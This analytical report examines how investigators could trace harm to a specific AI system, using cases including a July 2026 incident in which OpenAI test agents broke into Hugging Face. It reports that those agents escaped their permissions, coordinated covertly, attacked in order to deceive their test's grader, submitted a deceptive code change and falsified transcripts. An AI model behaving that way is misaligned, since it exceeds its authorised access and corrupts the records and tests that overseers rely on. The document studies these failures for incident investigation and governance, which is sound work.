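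Even surprising evidence may not persuade a committed sceptic. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* describes a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock of people who disagreed about the risks of AI. The finding that would have changed their estimates most was an evaluation showing that an AI system could replicate itself and avoid being shut down. It would have raised the sceptics' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, which implies evidence about ten times more likely if they were wrong than if they were right. To move them to 50%, the evidence would have to be 999 times more likely. The essay defines a "convincing" warning shot as one after which more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development, which is a far higher bar than establishing who or what did the damage.

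Identifying the system may also not reveal how to repair it. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable source to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, found that the cabin's pure oxygen atmosphere had made the fire worse, and redesigned the spacecraft. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contrasts this with AI developers, who retrain a model until unwanted behaviour becomes rare, without working out exactly what went wrong inside it. Investigators might prove that a certain model caused a blackout but be unable to tell governments what would make the next version safe. That could lead to stalemate or strengthen the argument for a general suspension.

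None of this shows that governments would ignore a clear finding. It does suggest that the finding would have more effect on people who had prepared for it, which is similar to how Kingdon thought of focusing events. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* criticises the "fantasy of easy, free support" from a public that suddenly realises the safety campaigners were right. *Preparing for a warning shot* recommends planning particularly for ambiguous events, and notes that few people are doing so. If preparation matters most, an ambiguous event could achieve more with a prepared audience than a clear event could with an unprepared one.

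### Leaders who fear for their own lives

The AI researcher David Krueger thinks it is a mistake to assume that governments will act only after a disaster. In *Warning Shots: A Theory* (2026), he argues that people compare AI with the wrong problems. Politicians could usually wait for a disaster before regulating an industry, because their own lives were not clearly at stake. He argues that a single AI incident could kill everyone, and that there might be no smaller one beforehand. He expects that political leaders would treat AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power if they understood this. He adds that concern about AI has grown quickly since the start of 2026, and that job losses could also create the political will to stop AI.

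On this view, leaders would still need convincing evidence, but it would be about what AI systems could do in future. They would not need attribution, because there would be no harm to attribute.

Krueger's best example is nuclear weapons. Governments recognised how destructive they could be before anyone had detonated one, and after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete disarmament. But the example also counts against him, because the early recognition led governments to race to build the bomb. The superpowers discussed disarmament only after two cities had been destroyed, and then failed to agree on terms. A leader who recognises how powerful AI could be may likewise decide that the greatest danger is a rival getting it first.

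Another reply is that most people's beliefs about danger are emotional, and abstract predictions seldom change them. The person who made this argument to Krueger thought the warning had to be vivid but did not have to be real, so a film or a detailed scenario might be enough. A disaster would then be unnecessary, but there is little evidence that fiction has ever led governments to an agreement of this size.

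### What was known about the ozone hole

The ozone layer, a region of the upper atmosphere that absorbs harmful ultraviolet light, is a better historical test. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, would release chlorine there and destroy ozone. Governments signed the Vienna Convention in 1985, but it covered only research, monitoring and cooperation. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to limit CFCs.

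In May 1985, between the two agreements, a British team reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, where about 40% of the ozone had disappeared between September and October 1984. Atmospheric models had not predicted anything like it. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* says that this discovery spurred governments on to the Montreal Protocol. Records from the time show that those governments did not know what had caused the hole.

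There were two main explanations for the Antarctic ozone hole. Chlorine from CFCs might be destroying the ozone, or winds might be bringing in air that already contained little ozone. On 17 August 1987, a month before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the journalist Pamela Zurer reported that 160 scientists, engineers and technicians had gathered in Punta Arenas, Chile. They were about to send research aircraft into the stratosphere over Antarctica, and hoped the results would help to explain the hole.

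Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 (Burgess, 2015, *Benchmarks*). By coincidence, one of the expedition's aircraft made its most telling measurements the same day. As it flew south into the ozone hole, ozone levels fell and levels of chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine destroys ozone, rose. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) describes these readings as some of the most compelling evidence that manufactured chemicals were involved.

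The scientists were cautious about their results for months afterwards. The expedition's closing statement, which NASA published in *Airborne antarctic ozone experiment (AAOE-87)* (1989), described the findings as preliminary. Later in September, the Los Angeles Times, in *Antarctica's Ozone Shield Shrinks to Thinnest Ever*, quoted a NOAA scientist who attributed the hole to an "exquisite interplay between meteorology and chemistry". On 2 October, The Press (1987), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that the scientists still thought both mechanisms were at work and that it was too early to discuss what the hole meant for the rest of the world. In December, The Press, in *Experiments show ice factor in polar ozone depletion* (1987), reported that new studies had not proved that chlorine was to blame. The atmospheric scientist Richard Turco told the paper, "we are still stumped at what causes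 the ozone depletion".

Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, dates the proof of CFCs' role in the ozone hole to March 1988, six months after the signing. The published record roughly supports him. C&EN, the chemistry magazine Zurer wrote for, described a 1988 scientific meeting as the first public airing of the expedition's detailed findings, and a NOAA document list includes an article published that May under the headline that the proof was in.

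One source, a retrospective on NOAA's website, says instead that the expedition's results had an immediate impact on the September meeting in Montreal. Flights had been under way for about a month, so some delegates may have heard early results. But the readings of 16 September came too late to shape a text that governments signed that day, and the scientists themselves were cautious, so it is unlikely that anyone in Montreal had proof.

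The cause of the ozone hole was not yet clear by the working definition of an unambiguous attribution. Some scientists may already have thought it more than 66% likely that CFCs contributed, but the experts had not agreed, and governments could not yet inspect the detailed evidence. Governments did have a plausible account of how CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and an alarming event that fitted it. The *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023) describes the protocol as an application of the precautionary principle, because governments acted to prevent serious harm before scientists had resolved the uncertainty about cause and effect.

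This is strong evidence that a coordinated response does not always need clear attribution. It is weaker evidence for Krueger's view, because governments agreed to limit CFCs only after scientists had found the hole. The hole was arguably a warning shot, although scientists detected it by measuring the atmosphere and it was not a disaster with visible victims. The main fears were skin cancer, cataracts and damage to crops, so leaders had no special reason to think their own lives were in danger.

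Clear proof still seems to have mattered. The 1987 protocol froze the production and consumption of CFCs at 1986 levels from 1990 and required a 50% cut by 1999. Benedick writes that governments moved rapidly to strengthen it after March 1988. Other things changed too, including the prospects for substitutes, so the proof may not have been the only reason. The order of events suggests that uncertain evidence was enough for a first agreement, and that firmer evidence helped governments go further.

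The treaty's design made this easier. Governments had scheduled a review for 1990, and NASA expected the expedition's final results to inform it. A government that doubted the science could accept moderate limits in 1987, knowing that the parties would reconsider them. A scheduled review partly addresses the problem of the undecided remedy, because negotiators do not have to choose a final policy before they know the cause.

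CFCs are an imperfect guide to AI. By the mid-1980s, companies used CFCs in thousands of products, and according to Benedick powerful economic and political interests opposed meaningful controls. But customers wanted cold food and clean electronics, and would accept a different chemical that provided them. There is no obvious substitute for more capable AI that would give companies and armies the same advantages without the same risks. Governments might therefore be less willing to act on uncertain evidence about AI than they were with CFCs.

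### Where the disagreements lie

The views differ on four questions:

1. Can investigators find the cause, and soon enough to matter? If they usually can, a policy of waiting for clear attribution is at least workable. If they usually cannot, governments will have to act on suspicion, as they did over ozone, or not act at all.
2. How will people classify an event once the facts are known? The choice of remedy depends on this, and even an undisputed case of misuse can look like a reason to restrict AI or a reason to build more of it.
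3. Does a clear finding change what governments do? Soares expects it to change little. The ozone treaty suggests that it may affect how strict an agreement is more than whether there is one.
4. Whose finding counts? Public opinion may be enough to start a negotiation, but a government that stands to lose from an agreement can reject both foreign public opinion and a foreign developer's account of its own records.

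## How investigators trace harm to a particular AI system

Whether investigators can find the cause of an AI disaster soon enough to matter depends largely on whether they can get the developer's and operator's records. Methods for analysing those records are still at an early stage, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent".

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and other dangerous industries and divides the possible causes of an incident into three kinds. System factors are the developer's choices, such as the training data or the code that connects a model to its tools. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information that the agent reads in a particular job. Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent did, such as overlooking a warning. The term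 describes behaviour and does not imply that the agent has a mind. Investigators need different records to test for each kind of cause, and one incident can involve all three. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends a customer's data to a stranger. The page is a contextual factor, the developer's failure to filter it is a system factor, and the agent's treatment of the instructions as a genuine request is a cognitive error.

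### Evidence on the victim's side

Investigators can start with traces on the victim's machines, such as the speed and volume of the commands and the style of any code left behind. After attackers breached nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, some campaigners against superintelligence called the speed of the code changes a clear sign of AI. Such traces can help show whether an AI system was involved. They also give limited evidence of whether the attack depended on it, since a job that no human team could have finished in time must have depended on some kind of automation. But an ordinary script is fast too, and an attacker can slow an agent down to human speed. Many programmers now use AI for innocent work, so machine-written code doesn't show that an agent carried out the attack.

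Intruders can also falsify what the victim sees. A US government advisory from July 2026, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), warned that Iranian hackers had tampered with the logic of industrial controllers. Equipment could then enter an unsafe state while the operators' screens looked normal.

Accounts and credentials can help investigators identify the specific AI system involved. If the commands that emptied a bank's accounts carried an access key belonging to one company's agent, investigators know which deployment to examine and who may be accountable for it. Matching credentials helped in this way after the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The method fails if someone stole the key. If hundreds of agents share one key, it identifies the company but not the agent.

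Network records show where commands came from, and sometimes whether the sending machine was exchanging data with a model provider at the time. They can help establish whether an AI system was involved and who was operating it. But attackers rent computers in other countries. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research by Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, on a hacking group linked to Iran. Unit 42 found that the group had used more than 65 machines leased from six European hosting companies. The machines ran genuine engineering software, so their traffic resembled an engineer's normal session.

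### Records that the companies hold

The provider's stored conversations are probably the most useful single record. They can show that an AI system was involved, which one, and what the user asked it to do. In the invented blackout, they would show whether somebody had told the agent to disconnect the lines. Conversations are weaker evidence of whether the harm would have happened without the system, because they record the help a user received, not what the user could have done alone. Users also lie about their purposes, for example by presenting an attack as a security test.

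Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and operators keep the inputs and outputs of every component, because an agent may contain several models as well as filters and other software. Companies often keep much less. In 2025, Anthropic stored conversations for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored, except where the law required it.

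Under these retention periods, providers delete records of misuse soonest when they have failed to detect it. Unit 42 concluded that the Iranian group had spent 18 months building its tools. If an attacker used a hosted model unnoticed for that long, an inquiry that began on the day of the attack would find only the last month of conversations. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping records longer for agents with risky powers, such as access to users' financial accounts. That would help investigators, but it would also mean keeping more private information about people who had done nothing wrong.

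Investigators can use the model's version and settings to identify the specific system and look for the same fault elsewhere. From a log of changes, they may also learn that a problem began with a particular update. But a developer can know which update caused a problem without knowing why. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. Although OpenAI had full access to the model and its training, it could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have caused the problem in combination.

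Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which can help investigators distinguish an unintended action by the model from obedience to a user. In one evaluation that Ezell and colleagues describe, an OpenAI agent wrote out a plan to cheat by skipping software tests. But written reasoning does not always reflect the process that produced the action, and developers who penalise a model for writing about cheating may end up with one that cheats without writing about it. A written plan to do harm is therefore stronger evidence than an innocent explanation.

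Ezell and colleagues show how little outsiders can establish without such records. In 2025, security researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the fault, which the researchers called EchoLeak. Public advisories described what had happened, but not whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or had recognized that it wasn't one and complied anyway, so outsiders could not judge whether the fix addressed the right problem.

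### Running the event again

The best way to test whether something made a difference is to re-run the system with only that thing changed. Investigators need the same model version, inputs and software environment, and the tools as they were during the incident. The developer has to provide access, perhaps at its own offices. Even then, web pages may have changed, and an emergency repair may have altered the evidence.

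Language models are also difficult to investigate because they usually choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the output varies, and a number called a seed determines the sequence of random choices. If nobody recorded the seed, the same prompt may lead to a different action. Investigators then have to repeat the run many times and compare how often each action occurs.

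Suppose investigators suspect that one sentence in a weather bulletin led the agent in the invented blackout to disconnect the lines. They run the agent 100 times with the sentence and 100 times without it. It disconnects the lines in 30 runs with the sentence (P1 = 0.30) and in 3 runs without it (P0 = 0.03). The attributable fraction is 1 − 0.03/0.30 = 0.9, so on these figures removing the sentence would remove 90% of the risk. The agent might still have disconnected the lines that night without the sentence.

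Even if the agent never disconnects the lines in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs would appear about once a day in an agent that performed the task 10,000 times daily, but investigators would need roughly 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. They might do that many for a program that writes text, but not for one that needs a full simulation of a power grid each time.

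### Names for individual agents

The blackout inquiry could not tell which version of the model had sent the commands. One remedy is to attach an identifier to an agent's actions. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposed identifiers for instances of AI systems, such as one chat session with a model, and compared this to identifying a particular Boeing 747. Investigators need to know which aircraft crashed and which others have the same design.

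An identifier's usefulness depends on what it is linked to. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) considers some identifiers that would connect an action to an agent's user, developer and operator, and others that would show only that some agent was involved. The first kind could identify the specific system and the people who might be held responsible. Neither kind would show whether the harm would have happened anyway or whether anyone intended it.

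*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which have meaning only inside one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. If a grid company used only local identifiers, a foreign utility that received a harmful command would need the grid company's help to interpret them.

Basic identifiers for AI systems are easy to build. *AICID* (2026) presents a working prototype for systems that contribute to scientific research, with a public record listing each system's underlying model, version and human operator. Scientists generally want their work to be traceable, so they have a reason to register, but criminals do not. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that thieves could steal identifiers and that attackers could use them to find targets. A bank could refuse commands that lacked an identifier, but that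 would also block ordinary software, which has none, and requiring one for every program might not be feasible. Identifiers would therefore help most with accidents at companies that follow the rules.

### Which agent, and at which step

If several agents worked on a task together, investigators may know who ran them but not which one went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could work this out automatically in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They collected logs from 127 multi-agent systems that had failed to answer practical questions, many of which required searching the web. Three experts identified the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive error, producing 184 test cases.

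Under one definition, an error is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned failure into success. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts as the cause. This is a but-for test with a tie-breaking rule. It works well for debugging, because it gives an engineer somewhere to start, but it would be contentious after a disaster. If one company's agent made a mistake and another company's agent was supposed to catch it but didn't, the rule would always favour the second company, because its agent's error came later.

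The researchers tested three methods: giving a language model the whole log at once, giving it the log one step at a time, and repeatedly asking it which half contained the error. At best, the model named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. In a hand-built system with five specialised agents, the best method found the right step 8.77% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 were not accurate enough for practical use.

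People found the job hard too. The three experts spent 84.3 hours, or about 27 minutes per case, and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. They discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, so the "correct" answers were partly matters of judgement. The logs were complete, but they might not be after a real attack.

These figures are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and current models would probably do better. Researchers have also proposed new methods, such as RAFFLES (2025), which *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) cites. But high accuracy in finding the cause of a wrong answer to a web search would not guarantee high accuracy in finding the cause of a cascade of failures across several companies.

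### When two matches count as one

None of this evidence is conclusive alone, but several weak clues can combine into a strong case. Suppose an AI agent empties accounts at a bank, and any of 1,000 deployments could have done it. If investigators have no reason to suspect one more than another, each has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000.

They examine one deployment and find two matches. Its access key appears in the bank's logs, and an unusual file name from the malicious script appears in its stored conversations. Assume that the guilty deployment would certainly show both matches, and that an innocent one would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing each by coincidence. Under Bayes' rule, each match multiplies the odds of guilt by 1,000:

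- before either match, the odds are 1 to 999, or a probability of 0.1%;
- after the first, they are 1,000 to 999, or about 50%;
- after the second, they are 1,000,000 to 999, or about 99.9%.

The last step is valid only if the matches are independent. A thief might have copied the deployment's whole working folder, including the key and the script, in which case an innocent deployment would show both matches. If q is the chance that an innocent deployment with the first match also has the second, the odds of guilt are (1/999) × 1,000 × (1/q).

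| Chance of the second match, given an innocent first match (q) | Probability that investigators have the right deployment |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independent) | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 90.9% |
| 1 in 2 | 66.7% |
| Certain (same source) | 50.0% |

The working definition of an unambiguous attribution requires 90% confidence in the system's identity. A 10% chance of a shared source brings confidence almost down to that threshold, even with the same number of matches. Investigators should therefore find out how each piece of evidence reached them before combining it with the rest, and a government that stands to lose from the finding has good reason to ask about this too.

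The calculation also assumes that the responsible deployment is on the list of 1,000. If 100,000 deployments were equally plausible, the probability that one with two independent matches was responsible would be only about 91%.

### Evidence that never existed

Open-weight models make it very hard to identify every system that might have caused the harm, because their users leave no conversations on a provider's servers and can retrain a model until it no longer behaves like the published version. Police might recover the model if they seized the computer it ran on, but otherwise investigators may never learn which system was involved.

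A careful attacker would prefer a model that nobody monitors, so the clearest cases will tend to involve hosted models and careless users. A government that based policy only on incidents with an identified system might conclude that hosted models were the main danger, when they were only the easiest to trace.

An attacker can also split the work between several models and accounts. One model looks for weaknesses in a network, another writes a program to exploit them, and a third drafts the ransom note. Each provider sees only a fragment, which may look harmless. To reconstruct the attack, investigators need records from all the providers before any of them deletes its part, and a provider that fears bad publicity may not volunteer its records.

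An engineered pathogen is even harder to trace to an AI system. Its genetic sequence might show that someone had altered it, but the organism would be identical whether its maker had learned how from a textbook, a colleague or a chatbot. Investigators would first have to find the maker, then look for evidence of AI help on the maker's devices or in an AI provider's records.

### The attack on Minnesota's water utilities

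On 26 and 27 July 2026, hackers interfered with control equipment at more than 30 community water utilities in Minnesota, according to Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026). In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, a pump stopped, and workers restored the flow manually within a couple of hours. The FBI confirmed similar attacks in at least seven states. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later put the number of targeted water systems at more than 100, CPO Magazine reported.

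Some campaigners against superintelligence suggested that the hackers might have used AI, but noted that nobody had confirmed it. Investigators and security companies concentrated on who was responsible, and suspicion quickly fell on Iran, which was at war with the United States. *A Leaked Memo Ties Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Utilities to Iran* (Greenberg, 2026) describes a message informing water companies that a Minnesota intelligence centre had found the attacks "aligned" with a campaign by Iran-affiliated hackers that CISA had described in April. The security company Tenable pointed to CyberAv3ngers, the group that Unit 42 studied, because the attacks resembled the group's earlier work.

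These two findings partly share a source, because Tenable and the Minnesota centre both compared the attacks with the campaign in CISA's advisory. If CISA misidentified the hackers in April, both findings could be wrong. Other evidence may be more independent. Another security company, Claroty, told Greenberg that it had found signs of a different Iranian group, Handala, but still thought Iranians were very likely responsible. An anonymous expert quoted in NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) said that intelligence linked the attacks to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

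By 12 August, when NPR published its report, the US government had not officially blamed anyone and no group had claimed responsibility. Minnesota officials had found similar timing and technology across the incidents but had not determined that every case had the same source, according to FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota*.

There is much less public evidence about AI, and it does not establish that the hackers used any. Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told NPR that he could not recall so many targets suffering operational effects at once. AI could explain that scale, but so could months of preparation and an ordinary program that searches the internet for vulnerable equipment. According to ThreatRoundup, Unit 42 reported in November that CyberAv3ngers had not needed a secret software flaw to get in, because the controllers it targeted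 were directly reachable from the internet.

Investigators have established that hackers used AI to attack a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, whose systems they broke into in January 2026. According to the news site Claw Times, Dragos reported in May that the hackers had used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, and that Claude had done most of the technical work. Dragos also found that Claude had identified the industrial control systems as a valuable target without being told to look for them. That finding came about four months after the intrusion, soon enough to inform a negotiation but probably after most of the public had lost interest.

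A provider might still find the Minnesota hackers' conversations in its records. Investigators would then know that AI was involved, and perhaps which model. They would still have to show that the AI made a difference, since hackers linked to Iran had already broken into water controllers in Pennsylvania in 2023, when AI agents could do far less.

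## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Two weeks before the attacks on Minnesota's water utilities, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company could tell almost at once that the intruders were AI agents, but not whose they were. They belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could hack. In Minnesota, by contrast, suspicion fell on a group of people within days, but nobody could say whether AI had played a part. The Hugging Face intrusion is probably the best-documented case so far of investigators tracing harm to a specific AI system, and they relied heavily on what OpenAI chose to disclose.

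### Five days in July

The attack ended on 13 July, and the public learned of it three days later from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company attributed the whole operation to "an autonomous AI agent system" that had carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend. Its evidence was a log of more than 17,000 events. The system seemed to run on software made for security research, but Hugging Face did not know which model it used. The company suggested that it was either a hosted model that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules or an open-weight model that had none.

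Both possibilities were wrong because they assumed that somebody meant to attack, when in fact a developer was testing an unreleased model. Hugging Face had good evidence that software was carrying out the attack, but much less about whether a person was behind it. The log might have looked the same if a criminal had picked the target, started the agents and left them to run.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached its data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.) On 19 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the company's research network. Staff linked it to agents taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses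 in software. Nothing in the alert connected the activity to Hugging Face. On 20 July, Axios reported in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) that an AI agent was responsible, but still could not say whose agent it was.

The connection emerged that same day. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files in an account the agents had been using for storage at another company. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two because its attacker had taken them. It also reported that it had found the same storage account, and the network name of an OpenAI server, in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

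Those three matches were not independent. OpenAI had found the credentials inside the storage account, so two of the matches could share a source. The agents had entered the account with a login that was already public, and another intruder could have done the same. The server's name was a more specific clue, but it too might have come from files in that account. OpenAI said only that the matching credentials made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

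Records that the two companies had kept separately made the case much stronger. OpenAI had transcripts of its agents attacking Hugging Face, and Hugging Face had its own logs of an attack. For example, Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruder on 13 July, the same day the transcripts show OpenAI's agents losing access.

OpenAI (2026) announced that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's reply to link the activity to the break-in. Ingram's *Should we be worried about the Hugging Face hack?* points out that Hugging Face had not identified OpenAI on its own either.

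OpenAI could have recognized the problem sooner. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. In late June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop the run. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary that accompanied the technical report, OpenAI estimated that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

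### How the account changed

The announcement of 21 July identified the company whose models were responsible but left out a lot, and within days researchers and executives were asking for more information. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who wanted OpenAI to share "far more details" so that others could learn from the incident. Over the next five weeks, several parts of the first accounts turned out to be incomplete or wrong.

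OpenAI attributed the intrusion to "a combination" of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month, and an unnamed model that it called even more capable. Hugging Face had been looking for only one model, and the headline of Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) also referred to one. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later told Fortune that the company had mentioned two models but that it was "a combination of different models", which seemed to allow for more than two. On 28 July, OpenAI described the unnamed model as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release.

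The August report named two models and attributed most of the activity to the prototype. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the prototype and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, though they could not exclude a small contribution from other models. Because GPT-5.6 Sol was on general sale, anyone who read only the July announcement might have concluded that a commercial product had done much of the damage. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents in the test also ran without the filters OpenAI applies for customers.

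Hugging Face's technical timeline of 27 July, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, refers throughout to "the agent" in the singular. But Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone.

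It may therefore make little sense to ask which agent caused the harm. Some agents made discoveries that others copied, and some assigned work to others. A few agents may have made essential early discoveries, but removing any one of the rest would probably have changed nothing. Almost none of the 700 would then count as a cause under a simple but-for test, as in the forest fire example. Halpern's later definition would treat many of them as parts of a cause. A regulator would do better to treat the whole test as the deployment that caused the harm.

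**The other victims.** On 28 July, Reuters reported that the agents had also accessed the systems of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. The next day, Hugging Face amended its timeline to clarify that the agents had not compromised Modal's infrastructure. They had used a program that a Modal customer was running there and had left unsecured. OpenAI counted four accounts at four outside services connected to the attack, and said that the agents had only read from two of them. If Modal had been a foreign company, its government could have believed for a day that an American AI system had broken into one of its cloud providers.

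The agents' "motive" here means the goal that best explains their actions and written reasoning. OpenAI announced in July that the models had been after the solutions to the test, and Hugging Face agreed that the goal had been to steal the answers. This reading was reasonable because the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets that seemed to relate to ExploitGym or a similar test.

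Wijk and colleagues read the agents' written reasoning and reached a different conclusion. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the answers and fail them for cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scoring program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

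Under both explanations, the agents would target ExploitGym files. The five datasets therefore gave investigators almost no reason to prefer one explanation to the other, and Hugging Face could not have settled the matter by studying its logs for longer. OpenAI had the reasoning that distinguished the two explanations. That reasoning is fairly credible because it described cheating and deception openly.

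OpenAI's publications of 26 August still differed in emphasis. The technical report describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. The summary adds that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct answer. The remedy may depend on the motive. If agents attack to steal answers, a developer can store the answers somewhere safer. If they attack to deceive whatever checks their work, nobody can take their test results at face value, including governments that want to use such tests to verify an agreement.

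### The outside investigation

To study the agents' behaviour, OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood did the work. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted gaps in this set, and on their third visit OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. To test how complete this collection was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board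 and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. They substantially revised their report after each return visit, so an inquiry that had ended on 31 July would have published a less accurate account.

The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, but the investigators could describe the terms of their work and state whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. They reported that it had not, apart from redactions noted in the text. OpenAI also limited the public version to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the version the investigators gave the company privately had more than 100.

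Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they wrote that this had affected their judgement calls during drafting and editing. They stood by their conclusions. Readers have to take some of this on trust, but few investigators admit to such a pressure.

OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. Several matters lay outside its scope:

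- how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own network;
- how much damage the intrusion did, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- whether OpenAI had investigated the incident properly, and whether its planned repairs were adequate.

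The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. Their own report, published the same day, therefore does not confirm OpenAI's account of the alerts it missed or of how it discovered its role on 20 July.

The investigators also had more material than they could read in six days. Transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). If the average was two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for one transcript and 130,000 hours for all 1,300, which is about 65 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents and checked samples by hand.

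Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they reviewed. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description, and the model reviewing the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they could not rule it out.

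Hugging Face had also needed AI to read its logs. It first tried Anthropic's models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In both investigations, people had to rely on AI summaries they could only partly check.

Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious cases but could not rule out subtler ones. An inquiry that had only the operator's transcripts could not easily detect such changes, which is a good reason to compare the transcripts with records from the victim's side.

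### Which questions the evidence settled

The table applies the five questions from the start to this incident. The last two columns are judgements about what investigators would probably have established in other circumstances.

| Question | What investigators established, and from whose evidence | If OpenAI had kept silent | If the model had been open-weight and its operator unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
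| Was AI involved? | Yes, by 16 July, from Hugging Face's logs | Settled | Settled |
| Would the harm have happened without it? | No, from both companies' records | Probably settled | Probably settled |
| Which specific system? | OpenAI's, by 21 July, from both companies' records; the two models by 26 August, from OpenAI's | Suspicion of OpenAI, but no identified model | Open, perhaps permanently |
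| Misuse, deployment error or unintended model action? | No sign that anyone directed the attack, from OpenAI's transcripts | Open | Open |
| Who answers for it? | OpenAI accepted that its models did it; legal liability remained open | Open | Open |

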